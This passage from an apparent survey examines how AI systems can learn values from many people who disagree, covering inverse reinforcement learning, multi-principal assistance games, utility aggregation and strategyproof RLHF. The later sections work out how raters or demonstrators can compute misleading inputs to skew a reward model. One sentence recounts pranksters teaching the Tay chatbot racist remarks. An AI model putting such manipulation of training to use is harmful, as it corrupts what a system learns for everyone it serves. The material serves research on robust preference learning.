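Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make a similar assumption. The analyst declares a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. The method then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. If a single true reward meets every limit, each new demonstrator can only narrow the set around it. Given enough variety, the set can pin down the optimal behaviour even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues also prove that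 common methods based on likelihoods or rankings can keep a fixed error in cases where their own method becomes as accurate as desired.

Suppose instead that one person always takes action 1, another always takes action 2, and the analyst declares both perfect. The first person's behaviour implies that action 1 is at least as good as action 2, and the second person's implies the reverse, so the reward must be equal for both actions. A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, so the analyst finds no contradiction and infers that neither person cares which action they take, when both may care a great deal.

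The result is still somewhat useful. If neither person ever takes a third action, the remaining set includes reward functions that assign actions 1 and 2 the same value, higher than that of the third. The intersection therefore keeps what the two people agree on but loses their disagreement. This is a weaker guarantee than recovering a reward, and the analyst may mistake the lost disagreement for indifference.

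### Sorting demonstrators by goal

Another approach sorts demonstrators into groups with different goals. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) recounts that Babes and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2011 that alternates between grouping trajectories (sequences of actions) and fitting a reward to each group. In 2012, Choi and Kim removed the need to fix the number of groups in advance. MaxMin-RLHF later used much the same method as Babes and colleagues, but with comparisons instead of trajectories.

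Algorithms that group people by their goals can mistake carelessness for a difference in goals. Suppose two shoppers are heading to the same electronics shop, but one walks straight there and the other wanders. A method that assumes they are equally careful may put them in different groups. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) therefore estimates K goals and H temperatures, or levels of carelessness, separately and allows every combination of the two.

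They prove that unlabelled trajectories determine the goals, the temperatures, the number of each and the share of trajectories in every combination. The result has several conditions:

- The analyst knows the environment and the discount factor, which are the same for everyone.
- People can get from any state to any other.
- Each trajectory follows one goal at one temperature from start to finish.
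- Every combination of goal and temperature occurs.
- The trajectories are long enough. A length of 2KH|S| − 1 steps is sufficient, which comes to 639 steps for two goals and two temperatures on a grid of 80 squares.

That length may be more than necessary, but short trajectories caused problems in simulations. With only 10 steps each, adding more trajectories improved the estimated rewards but barely improved the assignment of individual trajectories to the right group. Longer trajectories improved both. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, the method found the right number of goals and temperatures in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting.

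Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks, and found four goals and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that headed southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. This agrees with some theories of migration, but we have no independent record of what the storks wanted.

*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) presents a method, with a guarantee, for clustering fairly short trajectories. In a simulated grid, the method was 96.6% accurate, compared with 73.2% for a standard algorithm with random starting values. But the guarantee requires the groups to differ in what happens after an action, so it doesn't cover two people with opposite goals in the same environment.

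### The groups' units

Even if clustering recovers every group perfectly, we still can't tell how much each group cares. If we multiply a person's rewards and temperature by the same positive number, their choices don't change. Someone who picks one of two actions 73% of the time may prefer it by 1 unit at a temperature of 1, or by 10 units at a temperature of 10.

The theorems deal with this by convention. Cao and colleagues assume the temperature is known, and Zhu and colleagues rescale every reward function to the same overall size. Either choice is harmless when there is only one person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call rescaling unproblematic because it leaves the person's preference ordering unchanged.

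With several people, the convention can decide the outcome. In the pooling example, a good clustering method would find that two thirds of the people usually choose action 1 and one third nearly always choose action 2. If we assume that everyone has the same temperature, the preferences are 1.5, 1.5 and −4 units, and action 2 has the higher average. If we instead rescale everyone's rewards to the same size, the preferences become equally strong, the person who prefers action 2 merely seems to choose more carefully, and action 1 wins by two to one. Observing more of these three people's choices cannot show which convention is right.

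So the guarantee is weaker when demonstrators have different goals. Under the conditions above, we can recover what each group wants and how it trades one thing off against another, but we can't rank by average value without also assuming a way to compare the groups.

### Values and mistakes

So far we have assumed that every person chooses by the softmax rule, in which mistakes are random and mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if we drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. We observe only the behaviour, p(R).

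Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A man who eats cake every day may love cake and be good at getting what he wants. He may hate cake and always do the opposite of what would satisfy him. Or he may not care about anything and eat cake out of habit. All three accounts can predict the same behaviour in every environment, so observing more environments, which worked for Cao and colleagues, does not help. If a system knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

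Favouring simpler accounts is not enough to rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, hating cake and always failing to avoid it is almost as simple as loving cake and succeeding in getting it, since the program needs only two extra minus signs. The account with no preferences is among the simplest of all. A realistic account of human biases is arguably more complex, because it would have to specify when each bias operates and how strongly. That argument is informal, and the proofs depend on using a reasonable programming language, but the problem with the minus signs is hard to avoid.

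To infer values, we therefore need assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they cannot come from the observations alone. The softmax rule is one, and it rules out the explanation that the man hates cake.

Disagreement makes these assumptions harder to choose. When two people act in opposite ways, they may want different things, or they may want the same thing and one of them is making a systematic mistake. If one person keeps smoking and another quits, the smoker may care less about health, or may care just as much and keep failing to act on it. A system that serves both people has to weigh their interests against each other in the first case, but might help the smoker to quit in the second.

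Observing more people does not let us separate their values from their mistakes. We could assume that everyone has the same planner, meaning the same way of turning values into actions, so that all differences in behaviour come from values. But people's biases do seem to differ, and even under this assumption we could reverse the planner and everyone's values together without changing any prediction. If we let each person have their own planner, we can explain any disagreement as a difference in values, a difference in mistakes or some mixture of the two.

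We could ask a single person which of their actions they regard as mistakes, although Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such answers change with circumstances, even with the order of the questions. Several people may also give conflicting answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. The smoker and the person who quit might each say that the other is making a mistake, and a system that learns from both has to take some view of who is right before it can infer what either of them wants.

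## Does an assistance game still define a best policy when it serves several people?

In an assistance game, a person knows that a robot is learning from them and can act in ways that teach it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined this game for one human and one robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and proved that finding the best joint behaviour reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. The proof requires the human and the robot to share the same payoff, but a robot cannot do this with two people who want different things.

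### The game with one human

At each step, the human takes an action h and the robot takes an action a. The world moves from its current state s to a new one, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, h, a; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The best joint policy is the pair of policies that maximises

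E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ].

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that helps someone make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to this person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Staples are worth slightly more, so a person working alone would make two of them. But a robot that saw this would then make 90 more staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 47. If the person instead makes one of each to signal that the two are nearly equal in value, the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. Under the best joint policy, the person makes one of each whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is when θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55.

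The reduction theorem replaces the two players with one imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the human, such as "make one of each if θ is between 0.45 and 0.55". The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from the resulting action. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning without seeing the whole state. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. An optimal robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, rather than the full history.

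The planning problem can still be hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the coordinator has to choose among all the rules that map values of θ to human actions. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that nobody can program a real person to follow the coordinator's rule, so the theorem describes the best that a human and a robot could do with perfect coordination.

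This argument depends on the shared payoff at several steps. The coordinator can rank plans because each plan has a single expected total. The human has no reason to depart from the coordinator's rule, because whatever is best for the pair is best for the human. And a robot that is unsure about θ can average over its possible values, because they are rival hypotheses about one person's utility, all measured in the same units.

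### Adding a second human

The guarantee still holds if a second human wants exactly what the first one wants. If the two want different things, each plan has two expected total payoffs, one for each person, and "the best joint policy" is undefined until somebody decides how to combine them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a robot that maximises collective utility for people with competing objectives as an interesting extension. Fickinger and colleagues later defined a multi-principal game that requires a welfare function, usually the sum of the people's payoffs.

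Once we have a sum to maximise, the coordinator argument mostly works again. The coordinator now gives each person a rule, and the hidden state contains every person's θ. If each θ has ten possible values, there are ten possibilities for one person and 100,000 combinations for five people. The incentive step fails because each person cares about their own payoff and may do better by misleading the robot than by following a rule that serves the total.

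Honest people can also leave the robot without the information it needs. Fickinger and colleagues study a robot that first watches people choose among fixed options, then picks one option permanently. If a single person always chooses their favourite, the robot copies the choice and loses nothing. With several people, the robot's loss can grow in proportion to how long it runs.

For example, suppose Ann values three options at 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.49 and 0.51. The middle option has by far the highest total, 0.98, but neither of them ever chooses it. They would make the same choices if Ann cared only about the first option and Ben only about the third, so the robot cannot tell these cases apart, even though the middle option would be worth nothing to either person in the second case.

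### The exchange rate between two people

Even if the robot knows exactly how Ann and Ben rank everything, including gambles, it still lacks a number it needs. Suppose Ann and Ben share a cupboard of office supplies. Ann values each paperclip at 1 and each staple at 0, while Ben values each staple at 1 and each paperclip at 0.

| The robot makes | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Sum if we double Ben's utility |
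|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 90 staples | 0 | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The best policy changes from 50 of each to 90 staples. Any factor above 1.25 has this effect, and any factor below 0.8 makes 90 paperclips the best choice. Ben's behavior cannot show which factor is right, as with the demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning.

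The robot's designers therefore have to fix each person's scale by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two conventions for utilities that are a weighted sum of features. One makes the weights add up to 1, and the other gives the weight vector a length of 1. Both describe the same preferences, and the paper converts between them.

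What the robot makes can depend on which of two standard conventions is used to scale each person's weights. Suppose Ben values a staple six times as much as a paperclip, and Ann still cares only about paperclips. If each person's weights add up to 1, Ben's are 1/7 and 6/7, and 90 paperclips have a higher combined value than 50 of each item, 102.9 against 100. If each person's weight vector has length 1, Ben's weights are 0.16 and 0.99, and 50 of each has the higher combined value, 107.5 against 104.8.

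Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities across the options add up to 1. Someone who likes only one of five options values it at 1, while someone who likes four of them equally values each at 0.25, so people who are easy to please have less influence on any one choice. Another common convention sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. This makes the difference between Ann's best and worst outcomes count the same as the difference between Ben's, even if her life is at stake and he is only choosing his lunch.

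*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences under risk all add up utilities and differ only in the unit of measurement they implicitly use. The theory lets us state objectively which unit a method uses, but somebody still has to choose the unit.

Sometimes an AI agent cannot treat several people as one, even after they have agreed on units. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an agent that acts for several principals with different discount factors. The agent can merge principals who share a discount factor by adding up their rewards, but this doesn't work if Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. A reward five steps ahead counts for 0.59 of its value to Ann and 0.03 to Ben, so a plan that weighs them equally today gives Ann's wishes about 19 times as much weight by the fifth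 step.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain, Harsanyi assumed that every individual maximises expected utility, that society does so too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If society is also indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

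U = w₁u₁ + … + w_N u_N,

possibly plus a constant.

For a robot with several principals, the practical question is which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. When the principals share the same beliefs, every such policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed over time.

In the original office example, where Ann wants only paperclips and Ben only staples, this rules out tossing a coin between 90 paperclips and 90 staples, because the toss gives each of them an average of 45 of the item they want, and both would rather have 50 of each. The robot's three basic options all remain, and the best one depends on Ann's weight. The robot should make 90 paperclips if her weight is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine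 what the weights should be. Doubling Ben's weight has the same effect as doubling his utility, so choosing the weights raises the same problem as choosing the units of utility.

When the people agree about the facts, the guarantee weakens from one best policy to a family of them, one for each set of weights. Once the weights are fixed, the game becomes a single-agent problem again.

### When beliefs differ as well

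Suppose Ann and Ben also disagree about the facts. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993) proved that giving the robot a compromise between their beliefs as well as a compromise between their values usually conflicts with respecting the preferences they share.

The theorem concerns a group that acts like a single rational person, with one set of probabilities and one utility function, and that follows its members whenever they all agree. If the members' probabilities or utilities are independent, roughly meaning that no member's are a blend of the others', a weak version of this unanimity condition leads to some form of dictatorship. Under a stronger version, and given some minimal agreement among the members, no such group preference exists unless everyone has the same probabilities or the same utilities. Mongin later stressed that these results depend on technical assumptions,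 and that some compromises become possible when those are relaxed.

An example from Gilboa and colleagues shows where the conflict comes from. Two gentlemen consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore expect to gain from the duel:

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10.

A group that averages the two men's utilities prefers no duel, even though both men prefer one, because the average utility of a duel is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins. Unequal weights barely help. Even if the group adopts one man's beliefs completely, it prefers the duel only if it also gives his utility more than about 97.6% of the weight, which makes him close to a dictator.

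The conflict also remains when the group can suspend judgement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows both individuals and society to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It requires society to follow unanimous preferences, and never to rank one option at least as high as another unless some individual does. Society can then respect everyone's preferences only if all individuals hold the same precise probabilities.

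### Letting the weights follow the forecasts

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) keep the unanimity condition but don't require the robot to have a single set of beliefs. They ask which policies are Pareto-optimal if each principal judges a policy by the beliefs they hold when they create the robot.

Suppose a robot is about to divide a cake between Ann and Ben. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Ann is 90% sure that it will be red and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Ben when it is green, each expects

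0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

so both prefer the second policy.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow this policy. If Ann's weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below 1/3, Ben gets the whole cake. In between, the robot splits the cake. When Ann's weight is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these actions and could choose between them by colour, but one of the two people can still expect no more than 20.

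Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the robot always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[ U₁ ] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[ U₂ ].

Here P₁(observations) is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs gave to everything the robot has since observed, given the robot's actions. E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility under their own beliefs, updated on the same observations. The robot uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate what an action is worth to them, so it doesn't have to decide whose beliefs are right to make that estimate. But each principal's weight is multiplied by how well they predicted what happened. Critch (2017) gave an earlier version of the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and pointed out that existing algorithms for pursuing several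 objectives did not allow for such differences in belief.

Suppose Ann and Ben start with a weight of one half each. Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90% and Ben puts it at 10%. If it rains, the weights are in the ratio

½ × 0.9 : ½ × 0.1 = 9 : 1.

The office-supplies robot would then make only paperclips, because Ann's share of the weight, 90%, is above 5/9. If each person repeats their forecast for a second day and it rains again, the ratio of their weights becomes 81 to 1. If the second day is dry, their weights become equal again.

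As with the original assistance game, the proof reduces the problem to a single-agent POMDP. In this imaginary problem, a hidden coin decides at the start whether the robot is in Ann's world or Ben's. In Ann's world, events follow her beliefs and the robot's payoff is her utility, and likewise for Ben. The chance of each world is that principal's starting weight. An optimal robot updates its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are the shifting weights. However, Ann and Ben both exist and both still want things, so the robot is not discovering which of two hypotheses about a human is true.

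### For and against shifting weights

The main argument for the rule is that the principals themselves would want it. For any policy with fixed weights, there is a policy following the rule under which both would expect to do at least as well, and sometimes better. Critch and Russell hope this would make people more willing to share an AI system instead of each building their own. Their examples include families with household robots, companies with a common security system, and rival states that might otherwise race to build military AI.

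The strongest objection is that the agreement may rest on a mistake. In the cake example, Ann and Ben both expect to gain from the bet, but it produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls such agreement spurious because people express the same preference for conflicting reasons. This can happen even when everyone is rational. Mongin argues that someone judging what is best for society should consider people's reasons as well as their preferences, and that unanimity has no moral force when the reasons conflict.

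Gilboa and colleagues propose respecting unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its beliefs are a weighted average of individual beliefs. A robot that gave Ann's and Ben's utilities equal weight, and did the same with their beliefs, would assign red and green equal probability. It would value the bet at 15 for each of them and split the cake.

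Such a robot could still learn from who had been right. If it updated its averaged beliefs by Bayes' rule, then after a rainy day it would favour Ann's view of the future by 9 to 1, but it would still give both principals' welfare equal weight. Under Critch and Russell's rule, a principal who forecasts well also gets a larger share of what the robot produces, even if the forecast was about something irrelevant, like the colour of a cake.

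That share can become very large. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain at 60% every day, Ben puts it at 50%, and it rains on 60% of days. After 100 days the weights are about 7.5 to 1 in Ann's favour, and after a year they are about 1,550 to 1. If Ben had once said rain was impossible on a day when it rained, his weight would be zero permanently.

Ben accepted these terms when he expected to win, but he has little reason to honour them after losing. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their argument depends on the principals upholding the agreement after the robot has settled their implicit bets. They also note that their model leaves out the fact that real principals usually go on living alongside the robot and keep some control over it. A principal with almost no weight left might prefer to switch the robot off.

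The rule also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still does not want to change their own mind. This is demanding. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly keep disagreeing, whatever private information each has. If Ann's confidence in rain comes from a forecast that Ben hasn't seen, showing it to him would be better than betting. Critch and Russell suggest that future systems should help principals share information before the rule applies.

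The case for shifting weights seems strongest when a few informed owners have agreed to them. Mongin separates respect for what people prefer from respect for what they decide, and a contract can deserve the second kind of respect even if the owners' reasons for signing it conflict. This defence does not extend to a system that serves the public, because most people never agreed to let their share of its services depend on the accuracy of their forecasts.

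### How much communication agreement takes

If principals could agree about the facts by talking, the robot would not have to choose between these rules. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower bound on how much communication agreement can require.

In Nayebi's model there are N agents, who can be humans or AI systems, and M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents don't know the true state, and they start with different beliefs about it. They exchange messages until, for every objective, the expected scores of any two agents are very likely to differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that there are cases in which every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

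M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, so going from 2 agents to 100 multiplies it by 2,500. Greater precision is cheap by comparison, since reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the bound.

The agents in this theorem are perfectly rational, don't mislead one another, and have unlimited computing power and noiseless communication, so real people in the same situation could not do better. But the bound applies to cases that Nayebi constructed to be difficult, so it isn't an estimate of how much communication a typical group needs. Nayebi also proves that these ideal agents can always reach agreement eventually. The number of messages they need grows with the number of possible states. For agents with limited computing power, the time required by Nayebi's procedure can grow exponentially with the number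 of states.

The original assistance game assumes that the human and the robot share the same prior beliefs. The model drops this assumption but still assumes that every agent scores a fully known state in the same way, so the agents disagree about facts, not values. We could represent a difference in values by giving Ann and Ben an objective each, such as "how satisfied Ann is". They might then agree on how well a state meets both objectives and still disagree about how to trade one off against the other.

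The factor of N² also comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree. A robot that only has to learn what each person wants might need less communication. Nayebi concludes that developers should look for a small set of values that people can agree on, rather than try to encode all human values.

### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has made assistance games much more practical, but mostly for one human at a time. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help a player build houses in Minecraft. The assistant cannot see the house plan and has to infer it from the player's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

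A simulated player working alone completed 71% of the house on average and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the player completed 80% and placed or broke 158 blocks, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Human participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But the player and the assistant always work from a single plan, so the game can't represent two players who want different houses on the same plot.

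*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms proven to help a human and an assistant learn to work well together over many rounds. In the long run, the pair earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

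The human's preferences can change from round to round in this model, as long as the changes don't depend on what happened earlier in the game. The model could therefore describe a series of different people who each use the assistant alone for one round, but each person would have to know what everyone before them had wanted, because the human's algorithm uses the preferences from all earlier rounds. Adding up rewards over rounds would also mean comparing one person's utility with another's. The model would still not cover a single action that affects several people at once, which is where their interests conflict.

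Other recent papers also assume a single human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a robot that pursues one human's objective, which only the human knows at first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game as a signalling game, in which one human sends a message about their preferences and the robot maximises that human's utility. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* has several principals, but it takes their payoffs as given rather than having the agent learn them from behaviour.

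## Do overseers who disagree still have reason to report honestly?

In the original assistance game, the human has no reason to mislead the robot because the two share a payoff. The human may act oddly to teach the robot, like the person who makes one paperclip and one staple, but giving it false beliefs would only make it serve the human worse. A single rater also has no reason to lie, because training on honest comparisons leads to the policy that rater likes best.

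A robot that serves several people usually has to compromise, so honest answers no longer get everyone their favourite outcome. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small example with two raters and two answers, which we can describe by their detail and warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
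| b | 0.75 | 0 |

Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. If both report honestly, answer a has a total value of 1 and answer b has 0.75, so the system gives answer a and Ann gets 0.5. If Ann instead claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her reported value for a drops to zero, and b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Ann then gets 0.75 and Ben gets nothing.

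Maximising the minimum, as MaxMin-RLHF does, is also open to manipulation. If Ben gives each feature a weight of one half, honest reports again lead to a, which is worth 0.5 to both of them. The same lie makes a look worthless to Ann, so the rule switches to b.

### Gibbard's theorem

Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that hardly any rule can remove this incentive. He called a mechanism straightforward if everyone always has a strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other people do. Under any other mechanism, people sometimes have to guess what others will do and adjust. Gibbard's theorem states that every straightforward mechanism is one of the following, or a lottery among them:

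- One person chooses from a fixed menu, and nobody else has a say.
- The outcome is always one of the same two options.

In a majority vote between two options, voting for the one you like less can only help it win, so you have no reason to misreport. If one person is picked at random to decide, your choice matters only when you are picked, so you do best by asking for what you want. But with three or more options and several people influencing the result, situations will arise where someone does better by abandoning a favourite that can't win or by rating a strong rival lower than they really do.

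The theorem covers actions as well as ballots. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to a robot that watches one trajectory from each of several people and then produces its own. With finitely many trajectories, the theorem applies to any learning algorithm the robot might use, subject to a technical condition excluding trajectories that are best only for a knife-edge set of preferences. If people can have any preferences and care only about what the robot does afterwards, no algorithm can guarantee honest teaching unless one person decides or the robot has only two possible trajectories.

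### Computing a misleading demonstration

Some voting theorists have hoped that manipulation would be too hard to compute in practice. Fickinger and colleagues tested this hope on a common family of algorithms that treat all the demonstrations as the work of one slightly erratic person. These algorithms describe a trajectory τ by its feature totals φ(τ), such as the hours it spends in each room, and fit a reward by maximum likelihood. At the best fit, the robot's expected feature totals equal the average over the N demonstrations:

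E[ φ(robot) ] = ( φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N) ) / N.

A person who wants the robot to have feature totals f* should therefore aim for a demonstration with

φ(τᵢ) = N · f* − (the sum of everyone else's feature totals).

Such a demonstration may be impossible, so the method finds the closest possible one by minimising the squared distance. The unknowns are how often the demonstrator is in each state and takes each action at each step. The rules of the environment put linear constraints on these frequencies, so this is a constrained least-squares problem that can be solved in polynomial time.

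Suppose a robot will work for ten hours and will spend the average of what Ann and Ben demonstrate in the kitchen. Ann wants it to spend seven hours there, and Ben wants five. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot will spend six hours there. If Ann instead demonstrates 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, it will spend seven. Ben could respond by demonstrating one hour, and if they keep adjusting, Ann ends up demonstrating ten hours and Ben none. The robot then spends five hours in the kitchen, as Ben wanted, though neither person has demonstrated what they want.

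In a simulated grid, the solver found a misleading trajectory quickly. It requires the other people's demonstrations as input, which a real demonstrator might not know. The squared distance is also only a proxy for what the demonstrator wants, and Fickinger and colleagues called the result an approximate best response in an earlier version of the work. But a rough exaggeration can work, since even eight hours would have brought Ann closer to her goal. The difficulty of computing a misleading demonstration therefore does little to protect these algorithms from manipulation, although others might be harder to manipulate.

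### Demonstrations with consequences

A person who cooks a meal to show a robot what they like may also have to eat it. Fickinger and colleagues use such consequences to get around Gibbard's theorem. In their model, each person maximises

β · (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does afterwards).

Here β measures how much the demonstration itself matters to the person. It is unrelated to the temperature β in the work on distortion, which sets how reliably people pick what they prefer.

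Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Anyone who demonstrates something other than a favourite loses at least 1 unit of reward, weighted by β, and can gain at most M from the robot's action. If β is greater than M, such a lie never benefits the person telling it, whatever algorithm the robot uses. With rewards from 0 to 10, the demonstration would have to count more than ten times as much as the robot's action.

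Fickinger and colleagues define M as the highest reward for a single step, so this argument works for one-step tasks. Over T steps the robot could offer up to T × M, and β would have to exceed that. People with several equally good favourites can still choose among them strategically without losing any reward.

When rewards need not be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. Overseers lose less by lying when this gap is smaller.

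A smaller β can still reduce manipulation. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options, with ties broken at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. Ann values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the other two people votes for her second choice, and the other votes for her third. If Ann votes for her favourite, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4.

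With β = 0, a voter can gain by deserting their favourite whenever their second choice is worth more than 1/3 to them. This is true of a third of all possible preferences, if every combination of utilities is equally likely. With β = 1, each voter also receives the option they vote for. Ann now gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 from voting honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from deserting, so she stays honest. The share of preferences for which deserting can help falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

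We calculate that the share is 1/(3(1 + 2β)) in general, or about 1.6% at β = 10. It never reaches zero, because some voters like their top two options almost equally.

Honest demonstrations may still reveal only what each person likes best. To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that lets people take turns choosing an option, and carries out each person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People who prefer rewards sooner have a reason to choose in their true order of preference. An option earns 1/t points when it is someone's t-th choice, and options with more points are more likely to become the robot's final action. With m options, the best possible total reward is at most on the order of √(m log m) times what this method delivers.

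In 2016, pranksters on Twitter took less than 24 hours to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from users there, to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the sender.

### Exaggeration in reward modelling

When a rater clicks on the better of two chatbot answers, the click itself has almost no consequences, so β is close to zero. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models rank answers by Borda count, so raters can gain by misreporting.

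In the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, red beats blue by 7 points to 6, although three of the five rank the colours blue-red-green. If two of those three still rank blue first but falsely rank green above red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins.

If everyone does this, the result can be bad for all of them. Suppose three people rank the colours red-blue-green and three rank them blue-red-green. Honest reports give red and blue 9 points each and green none. If both sides rank the other side's favourite last, green, which everybody likes least, ties with red and blue at 6 points each.

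Raters can also exaggerate their preferences by answering too consistently, because the Bradley-Terry model treats consistency as a sign of strong preference. This is a problem even for methods that fit a separate reward model to each type of rater and average the scores.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can do great damage. Suppose nine raters value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, while a tenth values a at 0 and b at 0.01. The tenth rater reports a value of 10 for b by claiming to care greatly about a feature of b that nobody values. Answer b then wins by 10 to 9, and the total true value falls from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method for maximising total welfare can fail in this way, even with unlimited data. Their construction requires a limit on reported values loose enough for one rater to outweigh all the others.

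### The price of honesty

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies Gibbard's theorem. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater, and all of them share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Every other answer is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, but if one rater decides, whether chosen in advance or at random, the total is only about 1. A rule limited to two answers fixed in advance could miss all the good ones.

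Real populations may be kinder, as random dictatorship's limited losses in the four datasets of Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest.

### Restricting preferences

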